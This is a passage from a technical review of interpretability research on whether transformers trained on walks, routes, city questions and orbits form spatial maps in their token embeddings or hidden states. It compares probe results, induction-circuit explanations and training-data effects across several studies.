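Park attributes the convergence to the variety of tasks, reasoning that fewer arrangements can serve two tasks than one. This fits the results, but the two-task networks also saw more distinct data. All networks processed 42 million rows, so single-task networks went through the same million examples 42 times, while two-task networks went through two million examples 21 times. Training one network on two million distinct distance questions would show how much of the convergence comes from less repetition.

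### New cities that end up off the map

Park also added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic Ocean, which he calls Atlantis, to the network that had learned all seven tasks. He fine-tuned it on 100,000 questions of a single kind that involved Atlantis, mixed with some of the old data, and tested whether it could also answer the other kinds of question about the new cities. Fine-tuning on angle questions improved its answers about Atlantis considerably on every task, while fine-tuning on distance questions improved only its answers about distances. A lack of examples probably doesn't explain the difference, since each new city appeared in about a thousand questions or more.

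Park expected two tasks together to work at least as well as the better one alone, since adding a task should do no harm if the training examples don't contradict each other. Pairs that included the distance task regularly did worse than that. He then fitted a probe on 4,000 of the original cities and used it to locate Atlantis. The errors were nearly ten times larger when the fine-tuning had included distances. A network with four times as many parameters had the same weakness on the tasks, so limited capacity is an unlikely cause.

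When the model's training data included Atlantis from the beginning, the probe located Atlantis cities as accurately as other cities, even though it was fitted without them. This is good evidence that the hidden states contain real coordinates, because it tests the probe on a whole held-out region. It also means the fine-tuning problem is unrelated to Atlantis's location.

Park suspects that training on distances represents new cities along directions that the other tasks don't use, but he presents the link as a correlation. The tokenisation may also contribute. A city with its own token would add a row to the embedding matrix, which training could change without disturbing other cities. Cities here don't have their own tokens, so the network can only learn a new one by changing weights that all the cities share. Nobody has tested whether distance questions would cause the same damage with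 one token per city.

### Different walks on the same grid or ring

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) compares three tasks on an unbounded square grid. In each, a walker starts at the origin and takes 20 steps. It must return to the origin in the first task, end at one of two points in the second, and return to the origin while avoiding four obstacles in the third. The network predicts each of the first few moves from the moves before it. The only tokens are the four moves, so there are no embeddings of locations.

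All the transformers computed position in much the same way. The first attention layer averages the contributions of the moves so far, and opposite moves contribute in opposite directions. After three steps right and one up, for example, the average is (¾, ¼), which gives the position when multiplied by the number of steps. After this layer, the CKA between well-trained networks for different tasks was 0.95 to 0.97, and at least 0.72 when the least similar network is included. The next layer adapts the result to the task. For one pair of networks, CKA fell from 0.82 to 0.43 at that layer.

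The geometry agrees across these tasks from the start, unlike in the tasks about cities, probably because a step to the right means the same in all of them and attention can easily add up steps. A city's number has no meaning before training, and each task can give it one in a different way. The agreement also depends on the architecture. Sixty recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and carry a summary forward, predicted the moves equally well, but their hidden states mixed position with other information.

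A smaller example does use one token per place. In January 2026, Liu, who was lead author on *From Kepler to Newton*, published several blog posts about walks on a ring. The first, *Bigram 1*, trained a minimal network on ten places, with weight tying and a single linear layer between the embedding and the unembedding. When the walker could only move clockwise, two embedding dimensions were enough for perfect predictions, but the arrangement of the places varied with the random initialisation.

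Several arrangements work. The places can go around a circle in order, with a linear layer that rotates each vector by 36 degrees to reach the next place. Consecutive places can also be 108 degrees apart, with a layer that rotates by 108 degrees. The predictions are just as good, even though place 0 is then closest to places 3 and 7 and far from its real neighbours, 1 and 9.

When the walker could move either way, the network needed four dimensions. Liu's *Bigram 2* repeated this version with twelve random starts. The six runs that reached the best possible predictions had two or three directions along which neighbouring places had opposite signs. The other six had only one such direction and did slightly worse. The number of these directions can therefore depend on the random start, even when the ring, data and network are the same.

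### Orbits cut into thousands of bins

The places in the tasks so far were separate points, but planets move continuously, so their coordinates have to be divided into bins, with one token per bin. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a twelve-layer transformer on simulated solar systems with up to ten planets. This is the network whose embeddings Liu and colleagues probed. It represents a position with one token for *x* and one for *y*, and each coordinate has 7,000 bins, each about 0.014 astronomical units (AU) wide, where 1 AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The network predicted orbits accurately, but when the researchers fine-tuned it to predict forces, its predictions followed different, physically meaningless laws for different samples of data.

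Liu and colleagues blame part of this failure on the poor map in the token embeddings. The probes reach an *R*² of about 0.86. An embedding that recorded only whether a coordinate is positive or negative would score 0.75, and one that recorded only which third of the axis it falls in would score 0.89. Since the bins cover 100 AU evenly, an *R*² of 0.86 means a typical error of about 11 AU, or more than 700 bins. The Earth's orbit is only 2 AU across. With errors this large, a network can't calculate the distance between a planet and its sun from a linear map in its embeddings, although it might store positions in some nonlinear form.

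To find out what the map depends on, Liu and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on a simpler problem, a point that swings back and forth along a line. They varied the number of bins *V* and the number of training tokens *D*, and fitted the formula

1 − *R*² ≈ 0.52 × *D*<sup>−1.15</sup> × *V*<sup>1.33</sup>

For the extremes of their experiments, the formula gives these values of *R*²:

| Bins | 6,400 training tokens | 102,400 training tokens |
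|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.994 | 0.9998 |
| 1,024 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

Embedding width mattered much less than the number of bins. Adding dimensions improved the map only up to about eight. With 7,000 bins, 768 dimensions were no better than 32 and possibly worse, whereas reducing the number of bins to 128 improved the map greatly.

Liu and colleagues propose two remedies. The simpler one is to use fewer bins, which reduces precision. In their tests on planetary orbits, the best number of bins was intermediate and rose with the amount of data. The other remedy is to drop tokens, feed in the coordinates as numbers and train the network to minimise the squared error of its predictions. Small errors then build up and can send a predicted planet into the sun, so they added noise to the earlier positions during training. With a suitable amount of noise, this method predicted orbits better than tokens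 at every data size they tried. Without noise, it could do worse than tokens when there was plenty of data.

The second remedy works because it includes the coordinates in the input, which leaves the network no spatial map to learn. Its success is therefore not evidence of how a map forms in token embeddings.

Even with accurate positions, the other quantities a network represented depended on how many past positions it could use. Two networks learned from the same simulated orbits, and probes were applied to their hidden states. For the network that could use the last 100 positions, the probes recovered the parameters of the elliptical orbit almost perfectly (*R*² of about 0.998) but the forces less well (about 0.9). For the network that could use only the last two, they recovered the forces with an *R*² of about 0.999 and the ellipse parameters with about 0.9.

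### Which properties of the data matter

Training data in which neighbours follow each other isn't enough to produce a map. In *Bigram 4*, Liu built a network that could solve the two-way walk perfectly by placing 29 places around a circle and using two matrices, one to rotate in each direction. No circle formed in six runs from random starting values. With both matrices fixed as the identity, which leaves vectors unchanged, most runs produced a circle, but predictions were poor because every place was most similar to itself. When the matrices started as the identity but could change, the embeddings settled first and the matrices then learned the two steps, which gave the best possible predictions.

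This supports the idea that residual connections help form maps in transformers. The evidence is only suggestive, because the network has an unusual design and two-dimensional embeddings.

Neighbouring tokens don't have to follow each other either. In the swinging-point data, the point moves by about 0.12 per step on average, along a line of length 2. That is about 4 bins out of 64, or 60 out of 1,024. With 1,024 bins, successive tokens are rarely neighbours, but the map can still be good if there is enough data. This agrees with the account of training on neighbours, since adjacent bins have similar predecessors and successors even if one never directly follows the other. The cities are a more extreme case, though only for hidden states.

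How often each token appears probably explains most of the effect of bin number in the small experiments. The fitted formula can be rewritten as

1 − *R*² ≈ 0.52 × (*D*/*V*)<sup>−1.15</sup> × *V*<sup>0.18</sup>

where *D*/*V* is the average number of times a bin appears in training. If that number stays the same, going from 64 to 1,024 bins raises the error by a factor of only about 1.65. The probes' tendency to overfit small vocabularies could account for all of it. Liu and colleagues varied both quantities, so the dependence on data is well tested within this range, but this reading of the formula is an inference.

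The formula doesn't extend to the orbit network, which trained on 20 billion tokens, over a million per bin. It would predict an error of less than one in a million instead of 0.14. Liu and colleagues also found in larger runs that additional data helped less and less. Averages may hide part of the problem, because the bins aren't equally common. If all the orbits were circular, bins 1 AU from the sun along an axis would appear about 14 times as often as those at 40 AU. Bins beyond 42 AU, which only elongated orbits reach, make up 16% of the tokens but 41% of the variance that the probe has to explain. Computing *R*² separately for common and rare bins would be a simple check. The text also alternates between the positions of all the planets, so the next position of the same planet can be many tokens away, which may weaken the link between nearby bins.

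The usual training loss gives no credit for near misses. If the correct bin is 323, assigning a high probability to 324 is penalised as much as assigning it to 6,000. *Teaching Metric Distance to Discrete Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) proposes an additional loss whose target is highest for the correct token and falls off with distance. For digits, the target is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The targets for two neighbouring digits then have a cosine similarity of about 0.78, compared with 0 under the usual loss, so training should pull their output vectors together directly. This prediction follows from how gradient updates work, but confirming it would take an experiment on the embeddings.

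Regression on continuous coordinates also gives near misses a lower loss than distant ones, but it replaces the tokens too, so its success can't be attributed to the loss. The cities offer a weak counterexample. The answers are numbers written digit by digit, so a network that predicts 768 instead of 769 still gets most of the digits right. This is true of both the distance and angle tasks, but the distance task produced the least typical geometry, while the angle task produced a sheet.

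Finally, a token for a coordinate can't learn the same things as a token for a place. With 7,000 bins per axis, a separate token for every square of the plane would require 49 million tokens, most of which would rarely appear in the data. Coordinate tokens avoid this because the same *x* token appears wherever a planet has that *x*. But the embeddings for each axis can learn only the order of positions along it, so they can't reflect a wall that separates two places in one row but not in the next.

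*Hi-Token* (2026) takes the sharing further in a system that locates objects in images. It writes the coordinate 478 as separate tokens for 4, 7 and 8, with different tokens for each axis and each decimal place. All coordinates from 470 to 479 then share two tokens, so training on one also helps the others. The benefit is uneven, because 399 and 400 are neighbours but share no tokens. As with the city numbers, the embedding of a single digit can't represent a place, so the network has to combine several tokens in its hidden states.

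None of these studies compares place tokens with coordinate tokens on the same data, so the effect of choosing one over the other can only be inferred. The maze library from 2023 can write the same mazes in both formats, which would make the comparison straightforward. On a grid with a permanent wall, the embeddings of cell tokens could encode that two cells on either side of the wall are far apart, while those of row and column tokens could encode only the grid.

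## Maps in hidden states rather than in embeddings

If every text gives the places new names, the token embeddings can't hold a map of them. A map can still form in the hidden states. For example, linear probes decoded walls from the hidden states of jirpy, a maze network. Plots of hidden states and token embeddings look much alike, so it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other.

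### A grid with new names in every sequence

In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues trained networks with the GPT-2 small architecture (124 million parameters) on walks through 4×4 grids. Each walk is written as alternating places and directions, such as "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef", and the 16 places get new two-letter names in every sequence.

The network has to compute positions from the walk, but at first the walk doesn't determine them. A walk of two steps east could have started in any of eight places. A walk fixes every position exactly only once it has covered all four rows and all four columns.

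One network learned to predict the next step in 120-step random walks. Baumgartner and colleagues fitted linear probes for the coordinates to its hidden states, and the probes' *R*² rose steadily from 0.15 in the first layer to about 0.93 by layer 8. The probe's directions for the two coordinates were almost at right angles (cosine −0.04).

The study did not include the same probe on an untrained network. The poor score in the first layer partly makes up for this, because a probe that had overfitted its 500 examples would have scored well in every layer.

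In the last two layers, the arrangement changes to clusters of places with the same legal moves. Each corner forms its own cluster, places along the same side group together, and the four central places merge into one cluster. These nine clusters match the nine sets of legal moves in a 4×4 grid, which makes sense because the token after a place name is always a direction. So one network has two of the four kinds of spatial structure at different depths, with readable coordinates in the middle and grouping by legal moves at the end.

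*From Memories to Maps* (2025) describes a similar development in transformers trained to find rewards in unfamiliar environments. PCA plots of their hidden states show no spatial order when the context is short and a grid-like layout when it is long.

### Shortest paths instead of random walks

Baumgartner and colleagues also trained two networks to output shortest routes. The first received a walk that visits every place exactly once, followed by a start and a goal. The second began with the first network's weights and continued training with random walks of 10 to 50 steps in the prompt.

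In the first network's PCA plots, places that mirror each other across the grid's midline nearly coincide. The second network's plots show a noisy grid in the early and middle layers, which collapses into columns by layer 12. Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that random walks encourage a general map, while goal-directed training encourages shortcuts that suit the training data.

The mirrored plot must leave out information that separates mirror-image places, because these places often need opposite moves and the first network was 100% accurate on new shortest-path problems of the kind it had trained on. That information may be in weaker components, since the plot shows only the strongest ones. A coordinate probe would have helped, but the published probe results cover only the random-walk network. It is also unclear which grid the plot shows, because the pairs in its caption, such as (0,0)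 and (0,2), are mirror images on a 3×3 grid but not on a 4×4 one.

The networks differ in their loss as well as in the kind of route. The random-walk network had to predict about 240 tokens per sequence, whereas the loss for the others covered only the final route, which averages about four places. The maze networks hallway and jirpy also differ in both data and loss, which makes them hard to compare.

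### Removing the direction tokens

Baumgartner and colleagues tested at which layer the random-walk network no longer depends on the list of moves. They set the hidden states of all earlier direction tokens to zero at the input to one layer, but kept the latest direction and all the place names. The network then had to complete a loop. For example, the only correct answer after "aa NORTH bb WEST cc SOUTH dd EAST" is "aa".

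For loops of 4 to 12 steps, accuracy was near zero with the directions removed in an early layer and 100% with them removed at layer 8 or later. By then, the remaining tokens contain everything the network needs. This evidence is causal, and the change happens at about the depth where the coordinate probe levels off. It doesn't prove that the network uses coordinates, because a loop requires only the relative positions of places. For one step out and back, accuracy was already 100% with the directions removed at layer 2 or later, apparently because attention heads in the first layer look up the previous place.

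In the shortest-path networks, accuracy recovered gradually over the layers. These networks seem to keep using the directions instead of combining them into a complete map. But they had to produce a whole route instead of naming one place, so some of the contrast may come from the difference in tasks.

### A street map that looked incoherent

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, using a fixed street graph of 4,580 intersections. Each sequence consists of a token for the origin, a token for the destination, a series of moves such as "N" or "SW", and an end marker. After the first token, the text never names the current intersection, so the network has to keep track of it in its hidden states.

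The network trained on random walks did well on the usual tests. Its preferred next move was legal nearly 100% of the time, and a linear probe identified the current intersection with 99% accuracy. Vafa and colleagues nevertheless concluded from the network's behaviour that its map was incoherent.

One reason was a test called sequence compression. If two routes of the same length reach the same intersection and have the same destination, any valid continuation of one is also valid for the other. The test samples continuations after the first route and checks whether the network also accepts them after the second. The network passed for only half of the places tested. They also drew the street map implied by the network's routes, which contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers across other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate,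 the map drawn from those routes was far closer to the real one.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the same network's internals and reached a different conclusion. For each intersection, they averaged the hidden states from many visits into one vector. For 99.6% of intersections, comparing a new layer-18 hidden state with these averages identified the current intersection at least 90% of the time.

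The vectors also affect behaviour. In one experiment, Beckmann and colleagues took cases where the network was one move from its destination and replaced the vector for its current intersection with the vector for another intersection one move from the same destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the network then chose the move that would have been right from the other intersection. It never chose that move without the replacement, and it did so in 8% of cases when the replacement vector came from a random intersection.

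They attribute the bad routes to errors in locating the current position on an accurate map. Late in a long ride that is still far from its destination, the signal for the current intersection weakens and other intersections' vectors interfere with it. The network can then output a move that is legal at another intersection but not at the current one. Such errors aren't random, which might be why adding random errors to correct routes didn't reproduce the strange map.

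The compression test is also strict. As Beckmann and colleagues describe it, the test uses 30 continuations per pair of routes, and a pair fails if even one move has a probability below 1%. If each continuation has 60 moves and one move in a thousand falls below that limit, only about 17% of pairs would pass. In all 94 pairs that failed in their sample, the hidden states identified the right intersection after both routes.

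This explanation convincingly accounts for much, but not all, of the behaviour. When Beckmann and colleagues reinforced the correct position after every move, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, while the compression score rose only from 0.52 to 0.69.

### Coordinates and legal moves in the taxi network

Beckmann and colleagues then tested whether the intersection vectors contain geographical coordinates. They fitted a linear probe to 80% of the intersections and tested it on the rest. The *R*² was 0.988 for both latitude and longitude at layer 6. An untrained network with the same design scored 0.534 for latitude and 0.474 for longitude.

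The untrained network's scores are surprisingly high, probably because of the averaging. In training, a ride's origin is typically only nine moves from its destination, so rides through neighbouring intersections often share origins or destinations. Even random layers mix the vectors of the origin and destination tokens into later hidden states, so the averages for neighbouring intersections resemble each other. A probe can use this resemblance to estimate a location even though the network has no map.

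Training reduces the probe's typical error from about 70% of the coordinates' standard deviation to 11% (*R*² = 0.988). If the intersections were spread evenly over 20 km, 11% would be about 600 metres, so the probe recovers coordinates much less precisely than the network tracks which intersection it is at. The test intersections were scattered among those used for fitting, not held out by district, so the probe could interpolate.

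Beckmann and colleagues say they don't show that the network uses this layout. Their replacement experiment shows that it uses the vectors to tell intersections apart, which it could do just as well with arbitrary vectors. Better evidence that the network uses spatial information comes from a circular pattern in the hidden states that encodes the direction of the destination. Removing this pattern cut the share of long rides that reached their destination from 94% to 23%, while more than 99% of moves remained legal.

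The vectors group more clearly by legal moves than by location. There are 104 different sets of legal moves, and 91% of intersections have vectors more similar to the average for their own set than to the average for any other. Beckmann and colleagues also divided the vectors into 104 clusters. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, these clusters had an agreement of 0.574 with the sets of legal moves and 0.192 with 104 geographical clusters.

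Both comparisons are somewhat biased towards legal moves. The average for a set includes the intersection being tested, which raises the score when the set is small. Location is continuous, so dividing the city into patches separates some close neighbours and lowers the geographical score. Location still matters among intersections with the same legal moves. The closest fifth of these pairs have a mean cosine similarity of 0.290, compared with 0.213 for the farthest fifth.

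Beckmann and colleagues argue that this grouping makes the network more robust, because mistaking one intersection for another is harmless if the same moves are legal at both. The grouping also appears early in training. In a smaller network, after 1,500 training steps, the vectors gave the complete set of legal moves for 87% of intersections, but only 9% could be identified reliably. Learning which moves are legal helps a network that has to output moves a lot, even before it can tell apart the intersections where those moves are legal.

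### Random walks and shortest paths in Manhattan

The taxi networks also allow a better comparison of training routes than the small grids do. Vafa and colleagues trained one network on shortest paths, one on "noisy" shortest paths, for which they varied the street lengths, and one on random walks. The first, second and last rows of the table are from their study, and the other two are from Beckmann and colleagues.

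| | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers and width | 12 × 768 | 48 × 1,600 | 48 × 1,600 |
| Linear probe for the current intersection | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Intersections identified reliably from averages | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Error when steering by the direction pattern | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |
| Compression score | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The last two networks have the same design. The one trained on noisy shortest paths processed more tokens in total (8.4 billion, compared with 4.7 billion), although it went through a smaller data set five times. Its poor map is therefore unlikely to be due to too little training. This supports the claim that random walks produce a clearer representation of position, at least when the network only has to output moves.

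The size of the difference depends on the measurement. A trained linear probe finds the current intersection more than 90% of the time in all three networks, while comparison with averages suggests that two of them hardly represent it. In a separate experiment on the shortest-path network, Beckmann and colleagues found that the probe was right 92% of the time and the averages 54%. The network does encode the position, but not as a single stable vector for each intersection. Steering by direction works in all three networks, so they evidently learn the direction of the destination from goal-directed training, even when their current position is hard to read.

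### The embeddings of the destinations

In the taxi data, the intersection tokens are the most similar to the coordinate tokens in mazes, because each stands for the same place in every prompt. Beckmann and colleagues swap one destination token for another to see how the hidden states change, but they don't analyse the embeddings of these tokens. They find, for example, that a more distant destination usually weakens the signal for the current position. This shows that the destination token affects the hidden states, but the same would happen if its embedding were arbitrary and later layers looked up the location.

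The network must get the destination's location from the destination token, because nothing else in the prompt contains it. Two neighbouring destinations require the same moves from most starting points, so their embeddings should receive similar updates, which would tend to put them close together. When an intersection is the origin, it determines which first moves are legal, and this would favour grouping by legal moves. If the same token serves in both roles, its embedding may combine the two patterns. These predictions are based only on the training signal.

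It would be easy to check whether the embedding matrix contains a map, since the trained networks are public and reading the matrix requires no prompts or averaging. One could fit a probe for latitude and longitude to some districts and test it on others. The matrix has about 7.3 million entries, only half a percent of the network's parameters, so the network has plenty of room to store the layout elsewhere.

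### Ordinary words that rearrange into a grid

The most widely discussed case used a pretrained language model, Llama 3.1 8B. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", on a 4×4 grid. They gave the model a random walk on the grid, written as a plain list of words. After enough words, the model assigned most of its next-word probability to the grid neighbours of the last word.

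A PCA plot of the 16 words, each represented by the average of its hidden states at recent occurrences, turned into a grid as the walk grew longer. Walks on rings and hexagonal lattices produced plots with those shapes. Since the embeddings don't change, the rearrangement happens entirely in the layers above.

When the words were the days of the week, arranged around a ring in a new order, the first two components still showed the usual order of the week, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. The hidden states therefore contained both the structure from the model's original training and the one from the prompt.

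Park and colleagues measured the Dirichlet energy, which is low when neighbours on the grid have similar vectors. It reached its minimum shortly before the predictions began to improve rapidly. They took this to suggest that the model first learns the structure of the graph and then uses it to predict. They also proved that if vectors have the lowest possible energy without all collapsing to the same point or line, their principal components are the graph's smoothest eigenvectors. The proof explains why a plot of such vectors looks like the graph, but it doesn't show that the model minimises the energy, or why it would.

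Park and colleagues considered whether the model might simply copy earlier pairs of words. A perfect copier could name a valid neighbour of any word it had seen once. With a vocabulary of 16 words, their formula puts its accuracy at about 96% after 50 words of context, while the model took about a thousand to reach 90%. They concluded that copying can't explain the model's progress. The comparison rules out perfect copying, but an imperfect copier that needs many repetitions could learn as slowly as the model.

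### Copying and averaging over neighbours

The reply came in Arditi (2026), *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*. An induction circuit is a well-known way for transformers to copy, using two kinds of attention head. A previous-token head adds information about the preceding word to each word's hidden state. An induction head then uses this information to find what followed the current word earlier in the prompt. If "bird" came after "apple" before, the circuit predicts "bird" the next time "apple" appears, which is always a legal step in a random walk.

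Arditi switched off the attention heads that behave most like parts of this circuit. Accuracy fell from about 0.90 to 0.40 without the top 32 induction heads, and to about 0.30 without the top 32 previous-token heads. Removing 32 random other heads left it at about 0.85. The map's grid disappeared without the previous-token heads but was still there without the induction heads.

By this account, the grid is a by-product of copying. The word before "apple" in a random walk is always one of its neighbours. If each hidden state contains some of the preceding word, then the average over many occurrences of "apple" contains some of all its neighbours. Arditi tested this with 16 random vectors **e**<sub>*i*</sub> and a single round of averaging:

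**e**′<sub>*i*</sub> = **e**<sub>*i*</sub> + (average of **e**<sub>*j*</sub> over the neighbours *j* of *i*)

The PCA plot of the new vectors shows a clear 4×4 grid. Averaging strengthens patterns that vary smoothly over the grid and weakens those that alternate between neighbours. In expectation, the first two components contain about 37% of the variance, up from about 15% before averaging.

These vectors contain very little long-range structure. For interior words on a large grid, the cosine similarity would be 0.40 between neighbours, 0.10 between diagonal pairs and 0.05 between words two steps apart in a line. Beyond two steps, it is zero on average. The plot still looks like a map of the whole grid, for much the same reason that PCA produces horseshoes.

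The individual hidden states fit this account too. When Arditi plotted them separately, the state for "math" after "plane" lay between the averages for "math" and "plane", and the state for "math" after "egg" lay between the averages for "math" and "egg". Much of the tidy grid therefore appears only after averaging over contexts.

### How far the reply reaches

The induction-head experiment is the strongest part of the reply. The model lost more than half its accuracy while the grid stayed in place, which should not have happened if the grid were enough for good predictions. The experiment with previous-token heads is less informative because these heads supply the information for both copying and averaging, so removing them would damage both accuracy and the map under either explanation.

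Park and colleagues had also run a small causal experiment, changing only the first two or three principal components of a word's hidden state to match those of another word. When they changed two components on the grid, the model's top prediction was a neighbour of the other word 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the change. They say the components play some causal role but are not a full explanation. The result is compatible with copying, because a word's position in the plot also helps to identify the word, and an induction head that receives parts of another word's vector may look up that word's successors.

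The averaging account does not explain why the grid takes so long to appear. Previous-token heads are active from the start, and the average covers a fixed number of recent words, but the grid becomes clear only after many more words. Arditi acknowledges this and notes that real attention heads transform the preceding word's vector instead of simply adding it.

Simple copying also fails on a harder version of the task. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026), each place on a hidden 4×4 grid has four words, and the walk shows one of them at random. The researchers left out some pairs of words from neighbouring places, so the model couldn't have copied them, yet it still scored them higher than pairs from places that weren't neighbours. Averaging over neighbours might help here, since the four words of a place appear in similar surroundings and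 would get similar hidden states. An attention head could then take what followed one of these words and predict it after the others. If so, the map would be part of the solution in this task, although it is only a by-product in the simpler one.

A model may have such a map without being able to use it for anything else. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in four open models with up to 27 billion parameters. The models predicted the next step well when it came directly after the walk, but often failed when the walk was in the user's message and a few formatting tokens came before the answer. The map was equally good in both cases. One simple explanation is that the models predict the next step by copying. An induction head looks for earlier occurrences of the current token, which is no longer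 the last word of the walk once formatting tokens follow it.

Lepori and colleagues also gave the models examples of a rule such as "go two rows down" and asked them to apply it to another word. The models reached only about 40% accuracy on 4×4 grids, while some exceeded 75% when the prompt listed every word's coordinates. Lepori and colleagues describe the maps as largely inert.

This doesn't hold for all structure that forms in context. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six models sequences from random processes with hidden states. Linear probes could read out the probability of each hidden state, and interventions on the probes' directions suggest that the models use these probabilities for prediction. The probes recovered probabilities rather than places, but the finding is a good reason not to dismiss every such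 pattern as a by-product.

### What carries over to token embeddings

A map in the hidden states is not evidence of one in the embeddings. Experiments on networks that receive new names in every prompt can't show whether training arranges embeddings spatially, but they show that a network can navigate without such an arrangement. If a maze network's embeddings have no map, its later layers could still have one.

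The objection about averaging doesn't apply to measurements of token embeddings, because each embedding is a single vector that researchers don't average over contexts. An untrained network's embeddings also have no preceding words mixed into them. But training can have a very similar effect to averaging. With weight tying, a training step adds a little of each neighbour's vector to a place's embedding. In the earlier example, the similarities after one such step are exactly those that Arditi's averaging gives on a large grid. A map in the embeddings could therefore also begin as a by-product of predicting neighbours. The path-star experiment with frozen vectors is better evidence that such a map has a function than any result about hidden states.

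Grouping by legal moves suggests that the data format affects the embeddings, though nobody seems to have tested this. Places followed by the same tokens get similar updates. In a maze path, the next token is another place, so places that share next tokens are close together. In a text like "ab EAST cd", the token after a place is a direction, so places that share next tokens have the same legal moves. If the place names stayed fixed, the two formats could produce different embeddings for the same grid, with opposite corners dissimilar in both but central places that are far apart on the grid similar only in the second. Training one network on each format would test this.
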